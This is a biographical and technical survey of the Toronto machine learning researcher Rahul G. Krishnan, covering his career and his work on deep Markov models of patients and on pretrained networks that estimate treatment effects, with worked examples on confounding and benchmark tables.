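# Rahul G. Krishnan: career and research, from David Sontag's group to the University of Toronto

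## Education, appointments and research group

Rahul G. Krishnan is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. He works on causal inference (working out from data what causes what), generative models, and prediction and decision-making in medicine. As of November 2026, he was an assistant professor in the departments of computer science and of laboratory medicine and pathobiology, according to his University of Toronto home page. He is also a faculty member at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, to which the Canadian research organisation CIFAR appointed him in 2021, and a Tier II Canada Research Chair in Computational Medicine, a federal award for earlier-career researchers that he received in 2023.

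Much of his medical work uses electronic health records, which are hospitals' digital records of patients' diagnoses, test results, drugs and procedures. These observational data are plentiful because they come from ordinary practice, but they are easy to misread because nobody assigned the treatments at random. If doctors give the stronger of two drugs mainly to their sickest patients, more of those patients will die, and comparing death rates will make the stronger drug look harmful. This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when something, here how sick the patient was, influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. The ideal comparison would be between the same patient with and without the drug, but the record never contains both. In *Deep Kalman Filters*, Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag (2015) identify this missing comparison as the central difficulty of learning treatment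 effects from hospital data.

Two more terms recur in his papers. A deep generative model uses neural networks to model the probability of how data arise, often through unobserved variables. In a hospital, the unobserved variable might be a patient's true state of health, and the data would be the laboratory results it produces. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, for instance when a hospital starts treating older patients or changes how it prescribes.

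### Education

Krishnan earned a BASc in computer engineering at the University of Toronto, where he held a Pearson International Scholarship from 2008 to 2013, according to CIFAR. His interest in computational medicine dates from those years, according to CTV News' *Toronto scientist gets big award to study artificial intelligence in health care*. The Vector Institute's profile, *Rahul G. Krishnan*, lists his later degrees as a master's in computer science from New York University and then a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT. NYU gave him its Henning Biermann Award in 2016.

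Krishnan's work at NYU and MIT was largely continuous because he had the same senior collaborator, David Sontag, at both. Sontag, who supervised his MIT doctorate, was an assistant professor at NYU's Courant Institute from 2011 to 2016 and moved to MIT in 2017, according to MIT's *David Sontag*. Krishnan was writing papers with him in New York by 2015, including *Deep Kalman Filters*, whose third author was Uri Shalit, then also at the Courant Institute. Shalit also co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced deep Markov models.

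The other 2015 paper, *Barrier Frank-Wolfe for Marginal Inference* (Krishnan, Lacoste-Julien and Sontag, 2015), is about Markov random fields, which are probability models of many variables joined in a network. Finding the probability of each variable's values in such a model is generally intractable, so researchers approximate it by solving an optimisation problem. The paper's algorithm does this by repeatedly calling a solver that finds the single most probable configuration of the whole network, a task for which solvers are much better developed. The gradients of the objective grow without limit at the edge of the permitted region, which makes the usual convergence proofs fail. Krishnan and his coauthors therefore keep the search inside a slightly shrunken copy of the region, expand that copy as the search goes on, and prove that the procedure still reaches the true optimum. To their knowledge,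 this was the first algorithm with such a proof for the problem. The work is computational and involves no patients, and it reflects the background in inference algorithms that Krishnan brought to medicine.

Krishnan probably followed Sontag to MIT in 2017. No biography gives the date, so this estimate relies on the affiliations in his papers, which can be out of date. A December 2016 version of *Structured Inference Networks for Nonlinear State Space Models* (Krishnan, Shalit and Sontag, 2017) still listed NYU as their address. By October 2017, *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data* (Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman, 2017) listed him at MIT.

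His doctoral work extended beyond hospital records. His paper with Liang and Hoffman deals with text and film ratings, and he applied the same group of methods to recommender systems, detecting false alarms in intensive care, and modelling biomarkers in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

Krishnan publishes as Rahul G. Krishnan, but MIT files his thesis under the surname Gopalkrishnan. The thesis, *Advances in deep generative modeling for clinical data* (Gopalkrishnan, 2020), is dated September 2020 and lists Sontag as advisor. Toronto's hiring announcement gave a different title, "Inference and Learning in Deep Generative Models with applications to Electronic Health Record data". The MIT title is the one to cite, and Sontag's group also uses it on Clinical ML's *Rahul Krishnan* page. The longer surname also appears in the University of Toronto's *Three dozen U of T researchers awarded Canada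 Research Chairs*, which lists "Rahul Gopalkrishnan" as the new chair in computational medicine.

### Microsoft Research, 2020–2021

In the first four months of 2020, Krishnan gave the same talk, "Deep Markov Models for clinical data", at Microsoft Research, Columbia, NYU, Toronto, the Broad Institute and Google, according to the list of talks on his University of Toronto site. Microsoft Research and Toronto later employed him. After his doctorate, he spent a year at Microsoft Research New England, according to his University of Toronto profile. Toronto, CIFAR and the Vector Institute all describe him as a senior researcher there, not as a postdoctoral fellow.

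At Microsoft he turned to oncology, particularly histopathology images, which show tissue under a microscope. The University of Toronto's *LMP expands Artificial Intelligence expertise by welcoming Rahul Krishnan* (2021) describes the questions of whether a model can predict a tumour's genetic aberrations from a digitised slide alone and whether it can estimate how the cancer will grow. These slides often have billions of pixels, which is enormous by the standards of computer vision, so a large part of the problem is finding a compact representation of them.

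The results were published after he had left. Three papers on pathology images appeared in 2022, and the best known, on the model HIPT, was an oral presentation at the computer vision conference CVPR. HIPT processes a huge image somewhat as a language model processes a long document, building a representation of the whole from representations of smaller parts. Its training is self-supervised, so it needs no labels from a pathologist. In 2023 he published a review of machine learning in histopathology with his students Michael Cooper and Zongliang Ji.

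### The Toronto appointment

The University of Toronto announced his appointment on 24 September 2021. The pathobiology department presented it as part of an expansion in medical AI, alongside the hiring of Bo Wang and the launch of the university's Temerty Centre for AI in medicine. He received the CIFAR chair and a Discovery Grant from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada the same year. The grants page on his university site lists several smaller awards in 2023, followed by a Project Grant and a Team Grant from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research in 2024. His funding has shifted toward health, though it has never been exclusively medical.

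One of the 2023 awards, a CIFAR Catalyst Grant, paid for work with Russ Greiner of the University of Alberta on survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event such as death or relapse to occur. A patient may leave a study before the event, so the researcher knows only that it had not happened by then. Standard methods assume that leaving is unrelated to the patient's prospects, which fails if, say, people drop out because they have become too ill to travel. To relax this assumption, Krishnan and Greiner, with Cooper and Ali Hossein Foomani Gharari, published a method in 2023 that uses a copula, a function that ties two distributions together, to model the dependence between the time of the event and the time of dropping out.

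The Amazon Research Award of April 2023 got more attention in the press. It was worth $85,000, and Krishnan was one of 79 academics to receive one in that round. CTV News reported that the money was for studying the consequences of putting AI into health care, while the computer science department's notice, University of Toronto's *Rahul G. Krishnan receives Amazon Research Award* (2023), emphasizes using biomedical language models to improve clinical care. The two aims are compatible. Microsoft had just announced plans to add GPT-3 language models to Epic, a record system widely used in North American hospitals, and Krishnan wanted to know what would follow from decisions of that kind. His concern was that the standard of care changes over time, which is a form of the technical problem called distribution shift.

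His teaching covers the same subjects. According to the University of Toronto's *Machine Learning and Computational Healthcare*, he taught the undergraduate introduction to machine learning each autumn from 2021 to 2024, as well as graduate courses on health in 2021 and 2023 and on causality in 2022. The health course begins with how medicine differs from other applications, then works through recent papers and also covers fairness, interpretability and policy, according to the University of Toronto's *CSC2541*. In *Topics in Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of 2021, Krishnan credits slides to Sontag's MIT laboratory. He and Sana Tonekaboni have also run a course for health sciences students with little background in machine learning.

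### The research group

Krishnan's home page lists ten doctoral students in his group, along with postdoctoral fellows and master's students. He is the sole supervisor of Vahid Balazadeh-Meresht, Ethan Choi, Viet Nguyen, Lance Chao and Yeongbin Seo. He co-supervises Michael Cooper with Michael Brudno, Jerry Ji with Anna Goldenberg, Yujia Ma with Chris Maddison, and Steven Palayew with Mike Wainberg. He also co-supervises Mohammad Adnan, a student at the University of Calgary, where Yani Ioannou is the other supervisor.

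Most of his published work dates from his time at Toronto. The bibliography *Rahul G. Krishnan* lists at least 52 papers between 2015 and 2025, 43 of them from 2022 or later. A few are early and late versions of the same work, so the true number is somewhat lower. His research focus has also shifted. University of Toronto's *Rahul Krishnan* profile, from soon after he arrived, lists three themes: deep generative models, models that combine several kinds of data, and using data recorded over time to learn which treatments work. It does not list language models, which were one of the group's four research threads by 2026.

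**Causal machine learning** is now first on the group's list of research areas. Krishnan complains that the field's traditional tools have not followed the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods given more computation tend to overtake hand-crafted ones. The group trains one large network in advance, which can then estimate treatment effects from a new dataset with no further training. CausalPFN (2025) is the main example, and a post that Krishnan (2025) shared on Bluesky describes it as joint work with Layer 6 AI, a Toronto machine learning company. Related models put bounds on effects that the data cannot determine exactly, or predict survival times. In an earlier project with Maddison, published in 2024, Krishnan tried to estimate treatment effects directly from unstructured text.

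The group's work on **generative models** has moved furthest from clinical applications. Krishnan describes the aim as compression, since a model that predicts data well can also store it in fewer bits, and he wants to achieve this with as little computation as possible. Recent papers concern masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in hidden words over several rounds instead of from left to right. In the group's MDM-Prime models, a word can be partly hidden, so the network uncovers it in stages. Deep Markov models, which Krishnan worked on early in his career, belong to the same line of research.

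The group studies how to make **large language models** dependable in health and biology. Choi and researchers at the Vector Institute developed contextual fine-tuning, which teaches a model to learn faster from a new body of text. AutoElicit uses a language model in place of an expert to provide a statistical prior, a statement of what one believes before seeing the data. This is attractive where experts are scarce, but the resulting estimate can only be as good as the model's knowledge of the field. AMG-RAG is a system for answering medical questions as the underlying knowledge changes, using a graph of medical facts that software agents build. Krishnan has also helped test such models directly, including in a 2024 study of their performance on oncology examination questions and a 2025 paper on red teaming, the deliberate search for failures, in health care.

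The last thread, **decision-making in healthcare and biology**, is the most practical. The group builds a separate tool for each kind of medical data (HIPT for large images, SurF for long and irregular time series, and InterpreTabNet for tables) and looks for ways to combine them. It also develops methods for detecting when a deployed model has started to fail. Some projects address one narrow decision, such as which blood tests to order in intensive care. Transplantation is a recurring interest. In 2023 Krishnan spoke to the bone marrow transplant team at University Health Network, a Toronto hospital group, and later at its transplant symposium, on using deep learning to prioritize patients on waiting lists. A paper on the long-term survival of transplanted livers followed in 2024.

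## Modelling patients over time with deep Markov models

Krishnan's earliest medical work tried to simulate how a patient would have done on a different treatment, which hospital records never show. In *Deep Kalman Filters*, Krishnan and colleagues asked what a diabetic patient's blood sugar would have been on a different medication. They planned to train a model on thousands of records to learn how patients change under treatment, then run it forward twice from the same starting point, changing only the drugs.

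The first problem is finding that starting point. Diagnoses and test results are noisy, incomplete evidence of how ill a patient is, so the model includes a hidden state, z_t, a list of numbers that represents the patient's true condition at time t. A transition rule produces z_t from the previous state z_(t-1) and the treatment u_(t-1), with some random noise. An emission rule produces the observations x_t from z_t alone.

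The Kalman filter, introduced in 1960 and used in applications from GPS to weather systems, has the same layout, but both of its rules are linear, so a drug shifts the state by the same amount in every patient. Krishnan and colleagues replaced both rules with neural networks, so that a drug's effect can depend on the patient's condition. Their 2017 paper calls such models deep Markov models. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next step depends on the past only through z_(t-1) and the latest treatment.

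### Inferring the hidden state

Training adjusts the networks to make the recorded data as probable as possible under the model. Calculating that probability requires summing over every path the hidden state could have taken. An exact formula exists when both rules are linear and the noise is normal, but not when the rules are neural networks. For the same reason, there is no exact formula for the posterior distribution, the distribution of hidden states given a patient's record.

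The way around this is to train a second network, the inference network, which takes the record and outputs an approximate distribution q over the hidden states. For any q, however poor, the following holds:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. Its first term measures how well the inferred states account for the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that grows as the inferred states move away from what the transition rule alone would predict. The two sides differ by exactly the divergence between q and the true posterior, so a bad inference network makes the bound loose and gives the model a misleading training signal. For sequences, Krishnan and colleagues split the penalty into one term per time step. Each term compares two normal distributions and has an exact formula, so training is more stable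 than it would be if the whole penalty were estimated by random sampling.

What should the inference network take as input? The 2017 paper gets the answer from the model itself. The true posterior is a product of terms of the form

p(z_t | z_(t-1), x_t, ..., x_T)

where T is the last time step. Observations before time t drop out because they bear on z_t only through z_(t-1), which is already in the formula. Later observations stay in because z_t helped to produce them.

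A small example shows how much later measurements can matter. The state is a single number that starts at z_1 = 0, and each step and each measurement adds noise of variance 1. Before the measurement at step 2, the best guess for z_2 is 0. The measurement is x_2 = 2, which is as uncertain as the guess, so the new estimate is halfway between them, at 1.0. If x_3 is then 4, it also provides information about z_2, but it includes the noise from one more step as well as its own measurement noise. Its variance is therefore 2, and it gets half the weight of the other two values. The estimate of z_2 rises to (0 + 2 + ½ × 4) / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.6. In the same way, a bad result next month is evidence that the patient was already worse this month.

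The inference network in the 2017 paper, the Deep Kalman Smoother, copies this structure. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, runs backwards from the end of the record to time t, and another function combines its output with z_(t-1). The 2015 paper had already proved the factorisation, but its patient model used a network that processed the record in both directions.

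### Tests on digits, music and diabetic patients

In 2015 Krishnan and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem, "Healing MNIST". The patients were images of handwritten digits, and the treatment was a rotation. A small square in the corner of the image for three consecutive steps represented a passing illness, such as seasonal flu, and up to 20% of the pixels flipped at random. An inference network that used only the current image learned a model that captured the rotation but missed the squares. The network that ran through the sequence in both directions did best.

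The 2017 comparison was more systematic. On a simple linear system, where exact inference is possible, the Deep Kalman Smoother was as accurate as the exact method. Krishnan and colleagues then trained the same deep Markov model with four inference networks on four collections of polyphonic music, where each time step records which of 88 piano notes are sounding. The scores are negative log-likelihoods on music held out from training, so lower is better.

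| Input to the inference network | JSB | Nottingham | Piano | Musedata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state, present and later observations (Deep Kalman Smoother) | 6.605 | 3.136 | 8.471 | 7.280 |
| Previous state, all observations | 6.632 | 3.251 | 8.406 | 7.127 |
| Previous state, present and earlier observations | 7.020 | 3.446 | 9.375 | 8.301 |
| All observations, no previous state | 6.701 | 3.273 | 9.188 | 8.760 |

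This is roughly what the theory predicts. Removing the later observations worsens performance on every dataset. Adding the earlier ones to the Deep Kalman Smoother helps slightly on two datasets and hurts slightly on two, and it doubles the number of parameters. The deep Markov model beat an ordinary recurrent network on all four datasets, but a rival model, STORN, stayed ahead on Piano and Musedata even after Krishnan and colleagues added extra connections to their model.

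The patient data in the 2015 study came from a large health insurer and covered 8,000 diabetic and pre-diabetic patients over four and a half years, in three-month steps. The observations were age, sex, diagnosis codes, blood glucose and A1c (a blood protein that is high in diabetes). The treatments were nine anti-diabetic drugs. Krishnan and colleagues selected 800 patients who had started on metformin, the usual first drug, after at least six months of records. They inferred each patient's hidden state at the first prescription, then simulated what followed, once with the drugs the patient actually received and once with none. Without drugs, many more of the simulated patients had A1c above 8% or glucose in the top band.

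The 2017 paper repeated the exercise with 5,000 diabetic patients, 18 three-month steps, 48 yes-or-no observations per step and eight drugs. Models with neural networks in both rules fitted held-out records better than models with linear rules. Missing test results, which are common in such data, caused little trouble in the calculation because the observations are independent of each other given the hidden state, so a missing one drops out of the likelihood. The simulation again gave higher A1c without treatment.

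### Is the answer causal?

Krishnan and colleagues note that the result agrees with intuition and that the model found it without supervision. This agreement is a weak test, because it was easy to guess that diabetes drugs lower blood sugar, and neither paper checks the size of the effect against a clinical trial. The experiments also leave the original question open, since the simulation compared taking a drug with taking none, rather than with taking a different drug.

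In the 2015 paper, Krishnan and colleagues work out effects "under a causal interpretation of the model we posit", so their answer is causal if the assumed model is right. They do not try to discover the true causal structure. The causal interpretation also requires the record to contain whatever influenced both the prescriptions and the outcomes. *DeepBlip* (2025), a later method for estimating treatment effects over time, lists the usual conditions. The recorded outcome must be the one that occurs under the treatment actually given, there must be no hidden confounder at any step, and every patient history must leave some chance of each treatment.

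The last two are doubtful for the diabetes data. Most of the patients received drugs, and Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that this makes it harder to predict what happens without them. They did address one source of confounding. Doctors order A1c tests mostly for people they suspect of having diabetes, so having a test is itself a sign of illness. The 2015 model therefore includes a variable for whether a test took place, and the simulation sets it to "yes" for everyone. But a doctor may also prescribe according to a patient's diet, or a hunch about who will take the pills, and an insurer's records are unlikely to include either. Test results that the doctor saw but the insurer never received raise the same problem.

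The hidden state may not absorb these unrecorded influences. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested a related model without a time dimension, the causal effect variational autoencoder, which infers a hidden confounder from noisy proxies. When the true confounder was a yes-or-no variable and the model assumed a normal one, its estimates converged on the wrong effect even as the data grew, while an analytical method converged on the right one. When a linear version had one hidden dimension too many, two fits had indistinguishable lower bounds but different causal effects. This happened only rarely from random starting values, and a correctly specified linear model recovered the true effect. Still, a good fit to held-out data, which Krishnan and colleagues used to choose between versions of their model, does not guarantee correct counterfactual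 estimates.

In *Medical world models in healthcare*, a review of models that simulate patients, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) warn against treating forecasting, simulation under a chosen treatment and counterfactual comparison as interchangeable. The deep Markov model does the first two, but its counterfactual comparisons depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. Later work has not gone much further. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records, found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model, and judge most current work to be retrospective, task-specific or preclinical.

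### Rare features and small groups of patients

Krishnan's thesis also addresses two practical weaknesses of these models. One involves sparse, long-tailed data, in which a few features are common and thousands are rare. Health records fit this pattern, and so does text, since any given document lacks most of the words in the vocabulary. In 2017, Krishnan and colleagues found that deep generative models underfit such data and traced the problem to the inference network.

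Early in training, the inference network has trained on few examples of rare words, so it estimates the hidden variables poorly. The fit term of the lower bound then gives an unclear signal, while the penalty term consistently keeps the hidden variables close to their default distribution. Many of them stay there throughout training. On Wikipedia articles, a model with 100 hidden dimensions used about ten. Documents with more rare words also had worse estimates, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 on the training data.

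To fix this, they treated the network's output as a first guess. For each document, the algorithm improves the guess with up to 100 steps of direct optimisation before updating the model. They also reweighted the network's input so that rare words counted for more. On a standard collection of news stories, the two changes together cut perplexity from 396 to 331, compared with 550 for the best earlier model in their comparison. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia, ten passes through the data with the new method gave better results than more than 150 with the old one.

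The same changes took the model from below every competitor to slightly above them on MovieLens film ratings, and brought it close to the best on Netflix ratings. The extra optimisation increased training time on MovieLens from 8 hours to a day and a half. These tests used text and film ratings, so the benefit for hospital records is inferred from the shape of the data.

The other weakness is that flexible networks overfit when patients are few. Hussain, Krishnan and Sontag (2021), in *Neural Pharmacodynamic State Space Modeling*, argue that earlier models, Krishnan's own included, wasted what doctors already know. Those models fed the list of drugs into a general-purpose network and left it to discover how drugs work. The 2021 model replaces that network with three simpler functions, each based on a hypothesis about how treatment changes a disease:

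- Each part of the hidden state grows or shrinks by a limited factor, which depends on the drugs and on the patient's age, genetics and other baseline data.
- The state follows the "log-cell kill" model of chemotherapy, in which a dose kills a constant fraction of tumour cells and not a constant number. The drug effect fades as a course of treatment goes on.
- The state responds to treatment, holds for a while, and then drifts back towards its old level, as in a relapse.

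An attention mechanism blends the three, using weights computed from the patient's current state. The model also receives the time since treatment began and the time since the current line of therapy began. A general network could in principle learn to track these times, but it would need far more data.

The dataset was small, with records of 1,143 people with multiple myeloma covering 16 biomarkers and five drugs. Two thirds of the biomarker values were missing. On the 282 test patients, the pharmacological model scored 61.54 on an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The linear model scored 74.22, and a version of the 2017 deep Markov model, which was meant to improve on it, did worse at 79.10. Model size does not explain the gain, since the pharmacological model has 23,000 parameters, compared with 51,000 for the deep Markov model and 7,000 for the linear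 one.

Hussain and colleagues also trained on synthetic patients, where they could vary the number. Again, lower is better.

| Training patients | Linear | Deep Markov model | Pharmacological | Pharmacological, without the relapse function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.57 | 69.04 | 55.34 | 58.39 |
| 1,000 | 53.84 | 44.75 | 39.84 | 38.93 |

The synthetic data were generated using the relapse function, so the last column is the fairer test. Without that function, the model did just as well with 1,000 patients, but with 100 its lead over the linear model almost vanished. This suggests that prior knowledge helps most in very small samples, provided it is correct. The myeloma result is stronger evidence because nobody knows the true mechanism there, but it is only evidence about prediction. Doctors chose these patients' treatments in the ordinary way, so the doubts about causal readings of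 the diabetes model apply here too.

### Irregular records: the group's current work

The diabetes studies divide time into three-month blocks, but real records are irregularly spaced. An intensive care patient may have readings minutes apart and then go home for a year. *SurF* (Rezaei, Balaji and Krishnan, 2026) models the times of events directly instead of using fixed blocks.

The central quantity is the intensity, the model's expected rate of events given everything so far. Adding up the intensity over the gap between two events gives the expected number of events in that gap. If a patient in crisis generates four events a day and a stable one generates one a week, six hours of crisis and a week of stability both come to 1. According to the time rescaling theorem, if the intensity is correct, gaps measured on this scale follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the process.

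Statisticians have used the theorem since the early 2000s to check models they had already fitted. SurF uses it to train a neural network, which learns the accumulated intensity that turns the gaps between real events into exponential noise. To generate a new event, SurF reverses this mapping by drawing a random number from the exponential distribution and solving for the corresponding waiting time. Every dataset maps to the same exponential distribution, so one network can train on several at once. This was awkward before because each dataset's training loss had its own scale.

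Rezaei and colleagues tested three versions of the network on six public datasets with about 1.3 million events. After fine-tuning, the best version had the lowest error in predicting the time of the next event on five of them, though on two the difference was within the noise. On earthquakes its error was 1.228, against 1.367 for TimesFM, a much larger general forecasting model. They then left each dataset out of training in turn and forecast up to ten events ahead on it. SurF had a lower error than every other model tested under the same conditions on five datasets, but a much higher error than the best one on the sixth, Stack Overflow (1.559 against 0.861). The model can predict only the timing of events in a dataset it hasn't been trained on, not their type.

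Clinical records are among the motivations for SurF, but none of the six datasets is clinical. They cover shopping on Amazon and Taobao, retweets, taxi trips, Stack Overflow and earthquakes. SurF has no separate input for treatments, so unlike the 2015 model, it offers no direct way to estimate what would have happened with another drug.

The group has tried a different approach for irregular hospital records. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, give 48 hours of raw intensive care readings to a language model, which writes a short summary like the one a doctor hands over at the end of a shift. A second model turns the summary into a fixed-length list of numbers, which ordinary predictors take as input. Across three hospital datasets totalling about 128,000 stays, the method ranked first on 13 of 15 tasks when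 training and test patients came from the same dataset.

The aim was a representation that still works at another hospital, and the results on that are more mixed. Ji and colleagues trained predictors on one dataset and tested them on another without retraining, and their method lost less accuracy than most alternatives. For predicting deaths in hospital, it scored 0.72 after training on either of the two other datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that fill gaps in the record with estimated values fell to 0.50. A predictor trained at the target hospital, using the same summaries, scored 0.89.

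## Estimating treatment effects with pretrained networks

An invented example illustrates confounding. A hospital sees 100 patients with severe illness and 100 with mild illness. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe cases but only 20 of the mild ones, and the patients recover as follows.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
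| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. In the bottom row it appears to lower the rate by 14 points, because most of the people who took it had severe cases.

Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and the record only ever shows one. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean difference in outcome if everyone, rather than no one, took the drug. The individual-level effect is the same mean among patients who share the recorded characteristics x:

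τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Both are 10 points here, but they can differ. A drug that helped severe patients by 30 points and harmed mild ones by 10 would have the same average effect.

Comparing similar patients, as the first two rows do, gives the right answer only under an assumption called ignorability, which has two parts. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the drug must be unrelated to how they would fare. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. If doctors had treated all 100 severe patients, there would be no untreated ones to compare them with.

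If nobody recorded severity, only the bottom row is left. A second hospital could produce the same row by tossing a coin to decide who gets a drug that really cuts the recovery rate from 72% to 58%. Data from a million more patients would not help distinguish the two hospitals, so statisticians say the effect is not identifiable.

Even when ignorability holds, real records have too many variables for a simple table, and analysts must choose among dozens of estimators. The T-Learner fits one prediction model to treated patients and another to untreated ones, then takes the difference between their predictions. Inverse propensity weighting gives more weight to patients whose treatment was less likely, so each of the 20 mild patients who took the drug counts five times. Krishnan's group set out to replace the choice among estimators with a single network.

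### How CausalPFN works

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on so many simulated datasets that it can analyse a new one without further training. It takes in a whole dataset the way a language model takes in a prompt. The "prior" is the range of simulated datasets, which acts as the network's assumptions about what real data might look like. The best-known example, TabPFN, predicts one column of a table from the others. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025), in *CausalPFN*, built a version that estimates treatment effects. Training repeats these steps:

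1. Take a table, either one of 337 real ones from the public library OpenML or the output of a random neural network.
2. Choose some columns as the recorded characteristics. Choose two more and relabel them as the expected outcomes without and with treatment. These columns may have had nothing to do with any treatment, but every row now has a known effect. Noise turns the expected outcomes into actual ones.
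3. Assign treatment using a random function of the recorded characteristics and nothing else, so that ignorability holds by construction.
4. Delete the outcome that each row did not receive.
5. Give the network the remaining table and ask for the expected outcome of someone with characteristics x under treatment t. The network spreads its answer over 1,024 bins, and training moves probability towards the true value.

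The finished network has about 20 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. Training took at most a week on four graphics processors and then two days on one. Given a new dataset, the network predicts each person's expected outcome under both treatments. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect for that person, and the mean of these differences is the estimated average effect.

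Balazadeh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, the exact Bayesian version of this answer converges on the truth if, and only if, the training prior contains only identifiable effects. If both hospitals were in the training data, the same bottom row would appear with two different correct answers, and the network could at best spread its prediction across both. Step 3 excludes such pairs. The proof assumes unlimited data and covers only situations within the prior. It doesn't establish how accurate the actual network is on a few thousand patients, and no test can confirm that ignorability holds in a real dataset.

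### How well it performs

The main test used 310 datasets with known effects: 100 versions of IHDP (based on an infant health programme), 10 from the 2016 ACIC competition, and 200 based on Lalonde's studies of job training. The first four columns below give the typical error in individual-level effects, in thousands for Lalonde. The last two give each method's average rank across all datasets, and lower values are better throughout.

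| Method | IHDP | ACIC | Lalonde CPS | Lalonde PSID | Rank, individual-level | Rank, average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.58 | 0.92 | 8.96 | 14.40 | 2.30 | 4.45 |
| T-Learner | 1.73 | 0.76 | 9.22 | 15.16 | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| DA-Learner | 2.07 | 0.72 | 9.39 | 14.55 | 3.60 | 4.83 |
| X-Learner | 3.31 | 0.60 | 12.15 | 20.28 | 7.46 | 7.31 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | – | – | – | – | – | 4.41 |

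CausalPFN had the best overall rank for individual-level effects, even though most of its rivals had been tuned to each dataset. Its lead was large only on IHDP. It came sixth of twelve on ACIC, but this barely affected its overall rank because ACIC supplied only 10 of the 310 datasets. For average effects, the differences among the top three methods were within the noise, and one of those methods was inverse propensity weighting, a far simpler technique. For a decision that depends on the average effect, such as whether to give everybody a drug, CausalPFN would be more convenient but probably not more accurate.

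Causal training helps, but a good general-purpose predictor already does well without it. Ordinary TabPFN, which predicts outcomes with the treatment column switched on and off, scored 0.95 on IHDP and beat CausalPFN on ACIC with 0.54, but it did worse than CausalPFN on both Lalonde sets.

Balazadeh and colleagues also tested CausalPFN on data from marketing campaigns that had assigned customers at random. Such data don't show the true effect on each customer, so they ranked customers by predicted effect and measured how much of the benefit came from treating the highest-ranked customers first. On samples of about 50,000 customers, CausalPFN had the best mean score, 0.952 against 0.944 for the X-Learner, on a scale where the best method on each task scores 1. Without one campaign, by the grocery chain Lenta, the X-Learner would lead by 0.978 to 0.942.

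On the full tables, which run to 2.5 million rows, CausalPFN fell to last of five methods with a score of 0.924, while the simple S-Learner scored 0.985. The network could not fit more than 50,000 rows in memory, so it used a selected subset for each group of customers. Balazadeh and colleagues suspect that this caused the drop.

Unfamiliar data can make the network severely overconfident. When small versions were trained on one family of formulas, such as quadratic curves, and tested on another, such as cubic curves, their intervals contained the true effect much less often than they should have. The method corrects this with a temperature setting that flattens the output distribution. Because true effects can't be observed in real data, the method tunes the temperature against observed outcomes. In every experiment, the intervals covered outcomes no better than they covered effects, so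 correcting the coverage of outcomes made the intervals for effects either accurate or too cautious. This pattern was found in simulations and may not hold elsewhere. The full-size network needed less correction because its intervals were generally too wide already.

### Do-PFN and later tests

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, posted a similar network in the same month as CausalPFN. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, credit both as the first causal foundation models.

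Unlike CausalPFN, Do-PFN does not assume ignorability. It trains on random causal structures, including ones with unrecorded confounders. Its training data therefore include cases like the two hospitals, where the right response is a wide range of answers. Robertson and colleagues found that Do-PFN's uncertainty was suitably large in an unidentifiable test case, though their tests were mostly on synthetic data. On the benchmarks in the table above, CausalPFN was far more accurate, with an error of 0.58 on IHDP against Do-PFN's 6.07. CausalPFN's developers reported that comparison, and the benchmarks favor their network because the recorded variables account for confounding, as it assumes.

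There is still little independent evidence on how well causal foundation models perform. Stith, Cresswell and colleagues report that these models match or beat leading methods trained from scratch for each task, but Cresswell also co-wrote *CausalPFN*. Other Toronto researchers offer a more independent assessment. In *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that CausalPFN and Do-PFN learn a person's two potential outcomes separately and so treat them as independent.

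In the hospital example, half of the severe patients recover with the drug and 40% recover without it. If the two outcomes are independent, the drug rescues 30% of these patients (0.5 × 0.6) and harms 20% (0.5 × 0.4). If they are as closely linked as possible, it rescues 10% and harms nobody. The average effect is 10 points either way, but a doctor would want to know which case is true. Danisman and colleagues train networks on both outcomes of each simulated person at once, and report that in most settings this gives better estimates than the original networks did. They acknowledge that predicting expected outcomes, with the noise removed, as CausalPFN does, can be the more efficient way to learn τ(x). Nobody can learn from real data how the two outcomes are linked, so their estimates of how many patients a drug rescues or harms depend heavily on the simulator.

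### Bias from the training prior

The most serious criticism of CausalPFN comes partly from two of its developers, Krishnan and Balazadeh. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the simulated training data contain too little confounding, and that this can bias a network's estimates of average treatment effects no matter how much real data it is given.

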